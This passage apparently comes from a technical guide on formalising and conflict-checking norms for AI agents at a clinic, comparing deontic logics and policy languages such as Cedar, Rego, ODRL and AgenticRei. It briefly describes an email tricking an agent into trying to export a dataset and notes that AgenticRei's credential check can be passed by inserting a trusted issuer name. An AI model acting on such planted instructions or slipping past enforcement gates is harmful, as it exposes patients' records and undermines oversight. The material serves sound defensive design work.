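In the first row, sentences 1 and 2 yield O*t*, while sentences 3 and 4 yield O¬*t*. In the second, O*g* implies O(¬*g* → anything), so it would also follow that Jones ought to burn the house down if he stays at home. In the third, every conditional that begins with "if he goes" is true simply because Jones stays at home.

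A checker that used the first row would wrongly report a conflict. Jones has broken one of his norms, but the norms do not conflict, because he could have complied with all of them by going and telling his neighbours.

### Conditional obligation

A common response is to use a two-place operator, O(*p*|*q*), which means that *p* is obligatory given *q*. Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks possible worlds from best to worst, and O(*p*|*q*) is true if *p* holds in all the best of the worlds where *q* is true. An unconditional obligation has the form O(*p*|⊤), where ⊤ is a tautology.

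One ranking fits all of Jones's duties. The best worlds are those where he goes and says he is coming, followed by those where he goes without saying so, those where he stays at home and says nothing, and finally those where he says he is coming but stays at home. Going is therefore best overall, saying so is best if he goes, and saying nothing is best if he stays at home.

It is less clear what Jones ought to do now that he is staying at home. One might conclude O¬*t* from ¬*g* and O(¬*t*|¬*g*), by factual detachment, or O*t* from O*g* and O(*t*|*g*), by deontic detachment. Accepting both inferences brings the contradiction back. Many logicians therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Otherwise, a man who intends to commit a murder could acquire a duty to commit it gently, even though he could still refrain from it.

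Conditional obligation can also make N1 and N2 consistent, but together they then imply that it ought not to be June. Let *j* mean that it is June. N1 becomes O(¬*s*|⊤) and N2 becomes O(*d*|*j*), which together imply O¬*j*. In the best worlds nobody sends health records outside, while in the best June worlds the research agent does, so no June world can be among the best. If the clinic adds that N1 applies in June too, as O(¬*s*|*j*), it gets a contradiction, because the logic contains a version of D for every condition that can come true.

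### Input/output logic

In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, each norm is a pair (condition, demand) rather than a formula that can be true or false. The logic computes obligations from these pairs and the facts, which keeps norms separate from obligations. N1 becomes (⊤, ¬*s*) and N2 becomes (*j*, *d*).

The simplest method of computing the output has three steps:

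1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them.
2. Find every norm whose condition is among these statements.
3. Collect the demands of those norms and everything that follows from the demands.

The formula for this is out₁(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*))), where *N* is the set of norms, *A* is the set of facts, and Cn gives all logical consequences. Stronger versions can reason by cases, use what one norm requires to meet another's condition, or do both.

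Reusing demands is not always appropriate. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example in which John owes Peter $1,000 and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. If John's duty to pay could trigger the second norm, Peter would have to write a receipt before receiving any money. They suggest that an agent should assume its own compliance but not that of others.

Input/output logic in this basic form still explodes when norms conflict. The constrained version, from 2001, avoids this by leaving out norms. It looks for maximal subsets, meaning sets of norms whose output is consistent with given constraints and becomes inconsistent if any of the omitted norms is put back. For N1 and N2, the facts are *j* and *d* → *s*, and the same two statements serve as constraints:

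| Norms kept | Demands | Consistent with *d* → *s*? |
|---|---|---|
| N1 and N2 | ¬*s*, *d* | No |
| N1 only | ¬*s* | Yes |
| N2 only | *d* | Yes |

There are two maximal subsets, {N1} and {N2}. On a credulous reading, anything that follows from either subset is an obligation, so ¬*s* and *d* are both obligations, but their conjunction is not. On a sceptical reading, only what follows from each subset is an obligation. This leaves "¬*s* or *d*", which is weak but can still be violated. The research agent would violate it, and both norms, by sending some other health records outside while failing to send the dataset.

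The subsets also show which norms are involved in a conflict. If the clinic adds N4, N4 appears in both subsets because it plays no part in this conflict. A norm missing from at least one maximal subset is always part of some conflict.

Constrained input/output logic also handles Chisholm's example. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, treats ¬*g* as both a fact and a constraint. This removes the norm to go and help but keeps the other two, so the output is that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the reason for this treatment, which goes back to Hansson. What has happened cannot be undone, so the output should demand only what is still possible.

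This is good advice for Jones but can mislead a conflict checker, because the output no longer includes the duty he violated. *Detachment in Normative Systems* describes a similar problem in some conditional logics, which cannot express that an obligation has been violated. If the constraints at the clinic included the fact that someone had already sent records outside, N1 would disappear from the output even without N2. For a conflict check, the constraints should therefore contain domain facts such as *d* → *s* but not what agents have already done.

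The result also depends on which facts one assumes. N4 and N5 can conflict if an agent sends data and it is 22:15, but not if only one of these facts holds. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss several definitions of a coherent set of norms and leave open which is right. One definition tests each norm's condition separately and would miss this conflict. Another, suggested by a reviewer of their article, tests every consistent combination of the norms' conditions and would find it, but twenty conditions that can all hold together have more than a million combinations.

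Even for one set of facts, deciding whether something is obligatory in constrained input/output logic is generally harder than the problems a SAT solver handles, which ask whether a propositional formula can be true. Steen therefore breaks the task into a sequence of such problems. His prototype, rio, computes a finite description of all obligations in a situation, so an agent does not have to guess possible duties and test each one. He knows of no earlier program that does this for the constrained version.

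### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic is designed to settle conflicts that input/output logic can leave open, and it does so by ranking rules. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, which specifies the stronger of two rules when their conclusions contradict each other. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a contrary rule blocks it. A defeater is a rule that can block another rule's conclusion but cannot establish one.

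To derive an obligation, a program first looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. Each of these must either not apply or be overridden by a stronger rule that supports the obligation.

Suppose the clinic writes N1 as a rule for O¬*s* and N2 as a rule for O*s*, because the two conclusions must be directly opposed. Without a ranking, each rule blocks the other and the program derives neither obligation, which is how Governatori and Rotolo treat unresolved conflicts. The list of obligations is then the same as if the clinic had no rule about sending records. If the clinic ranks N2 above N1, the program derives the duty to send, but the list doesn't show that N1 forbids it.

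The logic is better suited to duties that follow a violation. It has an operator ⊗ that puts obligations into a chain, so the clinic could extend N1 like this:

¬*s* ⊗ inform_patients ⊗ report_to_regulator

The agent must not send health records outside. If it does, it must inform the patients, and if it fails to inform them, it must report the breach to the regulator. The second and third duties each repair a violation of the one before.

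### Deontic answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a general method for solving search problems and has fast, well-tested solvers. The programmer describes the problem with rules, and the solver returns answer sets. Each answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains only what the rules support.

ASP has two kinds of negation. `-p` means that *p* is false, while `not p` means only that there is no evidence for *p*. A rule with nothing to the left of `:-` is a constraint, which excludes any answer set where everything on the right holds. A weak constraint, which begins with `:~`, can be violated, but doing so adds a penalty. `[1:2]` after the constraint means a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and considers lower levels only to break ties.

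*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses weak constraints to represent norms. The following program applies a simplified version of that scheme to N1, with N3 as an exception. The act `send` means that the research agent sends a particular health file outside the clinic.

```
act(send).
forbidden(X) v -forbidden(X) :- act(X).
do(X) v -do(X) :- act(X).
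:- forbidden(X), do(X).
:~ -forbidden(send), not deidentified. [1:2]
:~ forbidden(X). [1:1]
```

The second and third lines make the solver try every combination of the act being forbidden or not and the agent performing it or not. The fourth excludes answer sets in which the agent does something forbidden. The fifth encodes N1 and its exception by penalizing answer sets that leave the act unforbidden, unless the file is de-identified. The last line adds a small penalty for every prohibition, so the solver does not add prohibitions that no norm requires.

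| File | Is sending forbidden? | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 | Best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known to be de-identified | Yes | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Not known to be de-identified | No | 1 | 0 | No |
| De-identified | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| De-identified | No | 0 | 0 | Yes |

For an ordinary file there is one best answer set, in which sending is forbidden and the agent does not send. If the clinic adds the fact `deidentified`, there are two best answer sets, and the agent sends the file in one and keeps it in the other, as a permission should allow. The `not` also provides a safe default, because N1 applies to any file that nobody has recorded as de-identified.

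The program reports no conflict between N1 and N3 because whoever wrote the fifth line has already resolved it. A checker should have reported the weak conflict before anyone encoded that decision.

Exceptions are also easy to confuse with contrary-to-duty obligations. Hatschka and colleagues discuss rules for holiday cottages that forbid fences but require any fence to be white. Treating the second rule as an exception makes white fences acceptable, although under the rules they are only less bad than other fences. The same mistake at the clinic would turn "never send health records outside, and inform the patients if you do" into "you may send health records outside if you inform the patients".

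If N1 and N2 have weak constraints with a weight of 1 at the same level, and the program includes the fact that sending the dataset means sending health records, the solver finds two best answer sets, one satisfying N1 and the other N2, each with a penalty of 1. If the clinic puts N2 on a higher level, only the answer set that satisfies N2 remains, but it still has a penalty at N1's level. So even after the clinic has set priorities, a positive penalty shows that no answer set satisfies every norm.

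Weights allow finer trade-offs, but the results are sometimes unwelcome. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is 3 points, and the penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. A shift with one nurse instead of three therefore adds 7 points, while ignoring three preferences adds 9. If the solver minimizes the sum of these penalties, it will leave two posts empty to satisfy three preferences.

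Norms can also be expressed as hard constraints. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents obligations, prohibitions and permissions as constraints that apply only under certain conditions, and reports that this resolves the contrary-to-duty paradox. But when hard constraints exclude every option, an ASP program has no answer set, and that result alone does not show which norms caused this.

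### Choosing a logic for a checker

The logics differ in what they would tell the clinic about N1 and N2:

| Logic | What happens | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic, with or without D | Collapse: every act becomes obligatory | That something is wrong somewhere |
| Conditional obligation | Collapse, or an absurd conclusion about June | Little, unless someone notices the absurdity |
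| Constrained input/output logic | Branch: one subset with N1, another with N2 | Which norms cannot be satisfied together |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Block without a ranking, prioritise with one | Nothing from the list of obligations alone |
| ASP with weak constraints | Branch at equal priority, otherwise prioritise | The alternatives and what each one costs |

A checker that has to report conflicts should use a logic that branches. Constrained input/output logic is the most direct choice because its maximal subsets identify the norms involved. ASP is probably easier to put into practice because its solvers are more mature than rio. All norms should then have the same weight and level during the check, and people can set priorities after seeing the conflicts.

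Defeasible deontic logic suits a running agent that needs a single answer. A clinic that has written its norms in this logic can still check them for conflicts, but the checker has to examine the rules themselves. It should list every pair of rules that have opposite conclusions and can apply at the same time, including pairs the superiority relation already settles, because somebody may have ranked them wrongly.

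Permissions such as N3 need a separate test in input/output logic because they never make an output inconsistent. Pigozzi and van der Torre keep permissions in a separate set and combine the obligations with one permission at a time to work out what is permitted. A checker can do the same by temporarily treating N3 as an obligation to send de-identified records. Given the domain facts, the output is then inconsistent with N1, and the checker can report a weak conflict.

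## Choosing a norm language

A logic determines what follows from N1 and N2, but the clinic also needs a language to write them in. Researchers, standards bodies and software companies have designed many such languages, for purposes ranging from licensing music to blocking an agent's tool calls. Most suit some of the clinic's norms well and others badly.

### What the clinic's norms require

N1, N2 and N4 look simple, but together with the decisions that surround them they make eight demands on a language:

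- **Modality.** N1 is a prohibition and N2 an obligation. A language that can only allow or deny acts has no construct for N2.
- **Addressee and role.** N1 binds every agent, N2 only the research agent.
- **Deadline.** N2 runs between two dates. N4 allows 60 seconds, counted from an event.
- **Exception.** The clinic may decide that N3 is an exception to N1.
- **Duty that follows an act.** N4 requires nothing until an agent has sent data outside.
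- **Class hierarchy.** N1 covers the trial dataset only if a program can work out that the dataset is a health record.
- **Default.** No norm mentions reading a record, so something has to settle whether agents may do so.
- **Precedence.** If the clinic keeps both N1 and N2, it needs a way to record which one prevails.

Some languages have a construct for a given requirement. In others, the author can get the same effect with extra rules, stored data or ordinary code. Both approaches may work equally well while the agents are running, but the second can make conflicts harder to detect. A checker can easily find every norm marked "obligation", but it will probably miss a duty spread over two rules and a database table.

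### Research languages for agents and contracts

CL, a language for electronic contracts from 2007, has an unusually rich vocabulary for acts. In the grammar that Santos and colleagues reproduce, `a & b` means doing two acts at once, `a · b` doing one after the other, `a + b` choosing between them, and `a*` repeating an act any number of times. The symbol `1` matches any act. `[a]C` means that clause C applies once *a* has happened, so N4 becomes:

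```
[1*][send_outside] O(write_audit)
```

CL can express the rule that writing to the audit store is obligatory whenever someone sends data outside, whatever acts came before. An obligation or prohibition can also include a second clause that applies if someone violates it. But CL cannot express clock time, so to keep the 60 seconds, the author would have to invent an act such as `tick` and count its occurrences. CL also has no classes, although it can record that two acts exclude each other.

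A bigger gap for the clinic is that CL's obligations have no addressee. Bonifacio and Della Mura (2018), in *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts*, illustrate the problem with a sale that involves a buyer, a seller, a bank and a carrier. The bank must not pay the seller until the buyer has confirmed delivery, and the carrier must not deliver until the seller has paid for shipping. Such clauses make little sense unless each one names its party. Their extension, RCL, puts the parties in front of the modality, and they supply a conflict checker for it called RECALL. In RCL, the core of N2 is:

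```
research_agent ↷ university  O(send_dataset)
```

The party before the arrow performs the act and the party after it receives the result.

InstAL describes institutions, which are sets of norms that govern agents in an open system. The food-import study by Li and colleagues used it, with norms that list a role, a modality, an act, a condition and a deadline. The condition combines the states in which the norm applies with a sequence of events, which suits N4:

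```
⟨agent, O, write_audit, ⟨any_state, [send_outside]⟩, sixty_seconds_up⟩
```

The deadline is an event, so another component has to measure the 60 seconds and report that they have passed. A translator then turns the norms into an answer set program for checking.

OWL-POLAR is stronger on classes because it builds on OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. Santos and colleagues give the form of its norms as α → N χ:ρ (λ:φ) / *e*. Here α is the activation condition, N the modality, χ the addressee, ρ the addressee's role, λ:φ the regulated act or state, and *e* the expiry condition. N1 is always active and never expires:

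```
true → F x:Agent(x) (a: SendOutside(a) ∧ record(a,r) ∧ HealthRecord(r)) / false
```

Once the ontology lists trial datasets under `HealthRecord`, N1 covers them without any change to the norm. OWL-POLAR's tools can check norms for conflicts and find idle norms, which either never become active or expire as soon as they do. This reasoning can take a lot of computing time, because checking an OWL ontology of this kind for consistency is intractable in the worst case.

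AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, is more convenient for exceptions. Merhout and Inclezan, whose nurse-scheduling program uses it, list its forms of rule. An author writes `permitted(e)` or `¬permitted(e)` for authorisations and `obl(e)` or `obl(¬e)` for obligations. The word "normally" marks a rule that allows exceptions. N1 and N3 could look like this:

```
d1(R): normally ¬permitted(send_outside(R)) if health_record(R)
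d2(R): normally permitted(send_outside(R)) if deidentified(R)
prefer(d2(R), d1(R))
```

The third line makes N3 prevail over N1, so the clinic should leave that line out until it has checked for conflicts. AOPL has no separate place for the addressee, so the author has to add the agent as an argument of the act. AOPL also has two ways to write a prohibition, `¬permitted(e)` and `obl(¬e)`, and a checker has to look for both.

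A strict rule in AOPL, one without "normally", leaves the forbidden act possible. Merhout and Inclezan's program adds a penalty for breaking the rule, so the rule remains a norm and not a hard constraint.

### ODRL and LegalRuleML

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web. It was designed for licences to digital content, and data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under explicit conditions, now use it too. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* has permissions, prohibitions and duties, each with an assigner (the party that issues the rule) and an assignee (its addressee). This is N2, with shortened identifiers and without the recipient:

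```
"obligation": [{
  "assigner": "clinic:management",
  "assignee": "clinic:research-agent",
  "action": "distribute",
  "target": "clinic:trial-dataset",
  "constraint": [
    { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "gteq",
      "rightOperand": "2027-06-01" },
    { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": "2027-06-30" }
  ]
}]
```

ODRL handles N2 well but N4 badly. In ODRL, a duty attached to a permission is a precondition. In one of the standard's examples, a listener must pay five euros before playing a song. If the clinic attached N4 to N3 in this way, the research agent would have to write to the audit store before sending the file, which is not what N4 requires. The clinic could define its own vocabulary for "within 60 seconds of sending" in an ODRL extension called a profile, but ordinary ODRL software would not be able to interpret it.

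The language has better support for duties that follow a violation. A prohibition can have a remedy, so the clinic can forbid agents to send health records outside and require them to inform the patients if they do it anyway. A remedy cannot have a further consequence, so the clinic could not add that an agent which fails to inform the patients must report the breach to the regulator.

ODRL has hierarchies of acts and collections of assets and parties. If `play` is included in `use`, a ban on using a file also bans playing it. A policy can specify that permissions prevail over prohibitions. An author could use these features to make prohibition the default by banning every use of the clinic's records, letting permissions prevail, and then permitting individual uses.

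Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* that the operator `lt` means "earlier than" for a date and "shorter than" for a duration, and that ODRL's operators do not distinguish the two meanings. They give every temporal term a fixed type so that a program can compare two policies reliably.

LegalRuleML is an XML format for legal rules, and it is the better choice for long chains of duties. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0*, published by a standards body in 2021, defines a `SuborderList`, in which each duty takes effect once someone has violated all those before it:

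```
<SuborderList>
  <Prohibition> send health records outside </Prohibition>
  <Obligation>  inform the patients         </Obligation>
  <Obligation>  report to the regulator     </Obligation>
</SuborderList>
```

The acts here are in plain English, but a real document would use formulas. LegalRuleML has a `Bearer` element for the addressee, a `Defeater` like the one in defeasible deontic logic, and an `Override` element to mark which of two rules is stronger. It can link a formal rule to the passages of law it came from, including several rules to one passage or several passages to one rule. It can also record competing interpretations of a passage, which might help if the clinic's lawyers disagree about whether de-identified records are health records.

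LegalRuleML is a format for exchanging rules, and OASIS deliberately did not tie it to any particular logic or ontology. OASIS provides a public repository of examples, but a clinic that writes N1 to N5 in LegalRuleML still has to choose a reasoner and translate the rules for it.

### XACML, Rego and Cedar

Access-control languages serve a narrower purpose. They decide whether a given agent may perform a given act on a given resource at this moment. XACML, an older XML standard, separates the program that decides from the enforcement point, which lets the act through or blocks it. A rule can attach an obligation to its decision:

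```
<Rule RuleId="N3" Effect="Permit">
  <Target> research agent, send, de-identified record </Target>
  <ObligationExpressions>
    <ObligationExpression ObligationId="write-audit-entry"
                          FulfillOn="Permit"/>
  </ObligationExpressions>
</Rule>
```

This obligation binds the enforcement point, not the agent. That might help the clinic, since the gateway could write the audit entry itself. XACML does not track whether anyone fulfils an obligation later.

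Cedar has two kinds of policy, `permit` and `forbid`. It refuses any act that no policy permits, and a `forbid` always prevails over a `permit`. A separate permission for N3 would therefore have no effect, and the author has to build the exception into N1:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send",
        resource in Class::"HealthRecord")
when   { context.outside }
unless { resource in Class::"Deidentified" };
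```

The keyword `in` also covers indirect membership, so the policy applies to the trial dataset if the clinic's data place it in a group that belongs to `HealthRecord`.

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA), is more general. Its rules compute results from an incoming request and from stored data:

```
deny contains "N1" if {
    input.action == "send"
    input.outside
    "HealthRecord" in data.classes[input.resource]
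}
```

Rego has no modalities, so `deny` is just a name chosen by the rule's writer, and the software that calls the rule has to treat the result as a refusal. The table `data.classes` has to list every class a resource belongs to, including the indirect ones.

### Policy Cards

Mavračić's Policy Cards, from October 2025, put more emphasis on documentation. A card is a JSON file that accompanies an agent and has ten sections, with the organisation's rules in one and the agent's obligations, the events to log and the procedure for changing the card in others. A rule can allow an act, deny it or require escalation to a person. In this format, N1 is:

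```
{ "id": "AR-N1", "subject": "any agent", "action": "send",
  "resource": "health record",
  "condition": "recipient is outside the clinic",
  "effect": "deny" }
```

A program can validate the card against a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a file must have and the type of each. The validator also checks other things, such as whether logs are kept for at least as long as the interval between reviews. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and a time limit, a sensible safeguard that most of the other languages lack.

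The schema in Mavračić requires only that the condition be text, so the validator would accept "recipient is outside the clinic" but also a nonsensical condition. None of the validator's checks compares one rule with another, so a card that contained both N1 and N2 could pass. A Policy Card is a useful record of who approved which rules and when, but the clinic needs another language for the conditions if it wants a program to reason about them.

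### Rei and AgenticRei

Rei dates from the early 2000s and covers more of the eight requirements than any of the languages above. Joshi and colleagues revived it in 2026 as the policy language of AgenticRei. Rei's policies consist of triples, short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. Here is N1, with one line of the ontology below it (`a` means "is a"):

```
clinic:IsHealthRecord a constraint:SimpleConstraint ;
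    constraint:subject   clinic:AnyRecord ;
    constraint:predicate rdf:type ;
    constraint:object    clinic:HealthRecord .

clinic:N1 a deontic:Prohibition ;
    deontic:actor      clinic:AnyAgent ;
    deontic:action     clinic:SendOutside ;
    deontic:constraint clinic:IsHealthRecord .

clinic:TrialDataset rdfs:subClassOf clinic:HealthRecord .
```

When AgenticRei loads these lines, a reasoner called RDFox works out all the indirect class memberships in advance. It derives that anything of type `TrialDataset` is also a `HealthRecord`, so N1 covers it.

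Rei attaches an obligation to a permission with the property `provision`. N4 can therefore depend on N3:

```
clinic:N4 a deontic:Obligation ;
    deontic:actor  clinic:AnyAgent ;
    deontic:action clinic:WriteAuditEntry .

clinic:N3 a deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor      clinic:ResearchAgent ;
    deontic:action     clinic:SendOutside ;
    deontic:constraint clinic:IsDeidentified ;
    deontic:provision  clinic:N4 .
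```

Unlike ODRL's duty, this obligation arises because the act was permitted, and the agent can fulfil it afterwards. But if an agent bypassed the system and sent a file without permission, the Rei version would not require an audit entry, whereas N4 as originally worded would.

Rei's fourth modality is dispensation, which releases an agent from an obligation. Unlike an ordinary permission, it lets the agent leave something undone. The clinic could use a dispensation to waive N4 for test transfers of invented data. Joshi and colleagues combine all four modalities in an example from banking. A payments agent may not make high-value payments by itself, but it may make them with a credential from the treasury. It must then report the payment to the authorities, unless a dispensation applies because the other party is exempt from reporting.

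The 15-day limit for that report appears only in a comment, which the reasoner ignores. A separate component, the obligation manager, tracks deadlines. This works while the agents are running, but a checker that reads only the rules could not compare N4's 60 seconds with the hour in N5.

AgenticRei makes each decision outside the language model, in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The model proposes a tool call or a message to another agent. The agent framework checks that the call is well formed, and an extractor reduces it to a triple such as (research_agent, SendOutside, trial_dataset). The extractor also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
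2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine looks for prohibitions and permissions that match the triple. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It also returns "default-deny" if it crashes, takes too long or finds no rule.
3. **Apply.** The software between the agent and its tools either carries out the call or returns a message about the violation. If the engine permitted the call, the software adds any new obligation to the result that the agent receives, and the obligation manager registers it.

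Because the model takes no part in the decision, AgenticRei would still refuse if an email tricked the agent into trying to send the dataset. But AgenticRei does not stop the email from misleading the agent.

The design raises three problems for the clinic. A triple has no place for the recipient, so the extractor has to decide whether a call counts as `SendOutside`. This puts part of N1's meaning in ordinary code, which a conflict checker would not read. The clinic would also need to add a permission for writing to the audit store, even though N4 requires that act, because the engine refuses every act without a permission. Finally, AgenticRei evaluates its policy when an agent acts, but N2's duty begins on 1 June without any act to trigger it, so the clinic would need something other than call interception to notify the research agent.

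In preliminary measurements on a single computer, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds for each decision, including the lookup of obligations. RDFox took under a millisecond of this, and communication between the components took the rest. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many rules or requests the measurements involved, so it's hard to know how long a decision would take in a hospital with thousands of rules. Even a delay ten times as long would hardly matter for an agent whose language model needs seconds to choose its next step.

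AgenticRei is still a prototype. It simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so anyone who could insert a trusted name into a request could pass. AgenticRei's designers are still connecting it to the frameworks that companies use to run agents. The system cannot make an agent write a missing audit entry, and its designers have not settled what should count as proof that the agent wrote one. Rei also lacks a static check for conflicts, as its designers concede, so the clinic could load N1 and N2 in May without a warning.

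### Could Rego and Cedar do the same?

Joshi and colleagues overstate the limits of engines that only allow or deny. They claim that their four requirements, including obligations and class hierarchies, are "structurally inexpressible" in such engines. They apply this to Rego and Cedar, and their abstract adds XACML. But they contradict the claim in parts of the paper, where they acknowledge that XACML has obligations, though without tracking, and that a Rego or Cedar author can write a separate rule that looks for an earlier log entry.

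In Rego, such a rule for N4 could look like this:

```
overdue contains s.id if {
    some s in data.sends
    s.outside
    input.now > s.time + 60
    not logged(s)
}

logged(s) if {
    some w in data.audit_entries
    w.send_id == s.id
    w.time <= s.time + 60
}
```

The first rule lists every transfer that is more than 60 seconds old and has no timely audit entry. A dispensation would take one more line, such as `not exempt(s)`. The rules are short, but other software has to store each transfer and audit entry, and a timer has to run the query, because Rego computes nothing until something calls it. AgenticRei needs similar machinery but comes with an obligation manager, which a clinic using Rego would have to build. Cedar cannot search stored events, so the clinic would have to do that in code and pass Cedar the result.

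Class hierarchies are easier. Joshi and colleagues write that policy writers using Rego or Cedar must either name every type of resource in a rule or maintain a separate list. Cedar's `in` operator makes it unnecessary to name every type, and a separate list is no worse than Rei's ontology, which somebody also has to maintain. They warn that a type missing from the list would go unprotected, but they grant that Rego and Cedar can enforce refusal by default. With that default, an agent can't touch a resource of an unlisted type unless some permission is too broad. OWL does have an advantage when class membership depends on more complicated definitions, for example if a health record is any file that mentions both a patient and a diagnosis.

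A Cedar policy can also forbid exports unless the request carries a credential from a named issuer. The exception is then part of the prohibition, so anyone allowed to edit the prohibition can widen the exception. Only Rei puts the priority between the prohibition and its exception in a separate statement, which the clinic can place under a senior officer's control and cite in an audit. Rego has no such statement, and Joshi and colleagues report that OPA settles conflicts by the order in which it loads bundles of policies.

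Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations or dispensations, but policy writers can reproduce most of the behaviour with extra rules and stored state. Joshi and colleagues don't give Rego or Cedar versions of their examples, so their work doesn't show how much extra effort this takes. The missing construct does make conflict checking harder. A program that compares norms would find N4 in Rei by its type, but nothing would mark `overdue` as a duty to write to the audit store.

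### The languages compared

In this table, "yes" means the language has a construct for the requirement, and "extra" means the author has to supply additional rules, data or code. O, F and P stand for obligation, prohibition and permission.

| Language | Modality | Addressee | Deadline | Exception | Duty after an act | Classes | Default | Precedence | Conflict analysis | Tools maintained today? |
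|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL, RCL | O, F, P | RCL only | extra | extra | yes | extra | extra | extra | Yes, including RECALL | Doubtful; RECALL dates from 2018 |
| InstAL | O, F, P | yes | yes | extra | yes | extra | extra | extra | Yes, between institutions | Doubtful; conflict work dates from 2014 |
| OWL-POLAR | O, F, P | yes | yes | extra | yes | yes | extra | extra | Yes, for pairs of norms | Doubtful; latest work dates from 2013 |
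| AOPL | O, F, P | extra | extra | yes | extra | extra | extra | yes | Possible through ASP | Research code from 2026 |
| Rei | O, F, P, dispensation | yes | extra | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | None at design time | Prototype from 2026 |
| ODRL 2.2 | O, F, P | yes | yes | extra | extra | yes | extra | yes | Research prototypes | Probably; in use in data spaces |
| LegalRuleML | O, F, P, right | yes | extra | yes | yes | external ontology | extra | yes | None in the standard | Unclear; standard from 2021 |
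| XACML | F, P, limited O | yes | extra | extra | partly | extra | yes | yes | Research tools | Probably |
| Rego | author defines | extra | extra | extra | extra | extra | yes | extra | None built in | Yes |
| Cedar | F, P | yes | extra | yes | extra | yes | always deny | F always prevails | Solver-based tools | Yes |
| Policy Cards | O, F, P, escalation | yes | extra | yes | yes | extra | extra | for exceptions | None; checks form only | Unclear; validator from 2025 |

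The last column is based mostly on publication dates and on whether companies use the language. This is weak evidence, so the clinic should check the date of a tool's latest release before depending on it. Rego and Cedar are the safest in this respect. Joshi and colleagues note that an industry guide to secure design recommends both Cedar and OPA.

Choosing the language with the most "yes" entries would be a mistake, because more expressive norms generally make verification computationally harder, according to *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018). The paper distinguishes norms about states, acts and patterns of behaviour over time. N1 only concerns single acts, while N4 concerns a pattern, since compliance depends on what the agent does in the minute after sending.

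The languages with the best conflict analysis have the oldest tools, and the languages with the best-maintained tools have no construct for N2 or N4. The clinic will therefore probably need two languages. AOPL is a reasonable choice for checking the norms in May, because it translates into ASP, which has mature solvers. Cedar could then enforce N1 at the gateway, and a small program could track the duties under N2 and N4.

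Keeping two versions of each norm creates the risk that someone will change one and not the other. If the privacy officer narrows N1 in Cedar and nobody updates the AOPL version, the next check will report conflicts with a norm that the clinic no longer has. Each norm should therefore have the same identifier in both languages, and whoever changes one version should have to change the other before the new rule takes effect.

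## Translating written policy into formal norms

Whichever languages the clinic chooses, somebody has to translate its handbook into formal norms. A language model can now draft them in minutes, but some drafts contain rules that could never work. The enforcement program will apply those rules too, so much of the effort goes into checking the translation.

### From handbook sentences to norms

Suppose N1, N4 and N5 started as three sentences in different parts of the clinic's handbook:

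- Health records stay in the clinic.
- Anything that goes out must be logged promptly.
- Please keep off the audit store while the backup is running.

The translation takes six steps:

1. Split the text into clauses that each make one demand. Keep the heading and the neighbouring sentences with each clause, because a policy often states a rule in one place and its exception in another.
2. Fix a vocabulary of acts and conditions. The acts are usually the agents' tools, and the conditions must be ones that a program can decide from recorded data. Without a shared list, one norm may forbid "sending" and another require "transmitting", and a checker will treat these as unrelated acts.
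3. Extract candidate norms by matching each clause to items in the vocabulary. A person or a language model can do this, preferably more than once, since two attempts at the same sentence often differ.
4. Check that each norm can work. For example, a norm about writing to the audit store can't depend on the recipient if that act has no recipient.
5. Replay the norms on recorded behaviour, and look for any that would have refused work everyone considers legitimate.
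6. Keep the source sentence with every norm, so that whoever has to settle a conflict later can see what the policy's author wrote.

Formalizing even these short sentences requires decisions that the handbook does not settle. The 60-second limit in N4 is one person's interpretation of "promptly". N5 forbids writing to the audit store, but "keep off" might also cover reading, and the backup may not always finish by 23:00.

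### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS automates most of these steps. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners built it to turn a written policy into gates like the ones Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand. Each rule has an identifier, a type, a list of the tools it guards, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks it until its condition holds. If a fact that the condition depends on is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it through, so NOMOS defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

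A person has to prepare the vocabulary first. The vocabulary for the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-Bench has 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". Each condition has a short program that evaluates it. Two tables record, for each condition, which tools can lift a block based on it and which arguments of a tool call it reads.

NOMOS then makes four passes over the policy:

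1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the document into clauses and notes the section each one came from.
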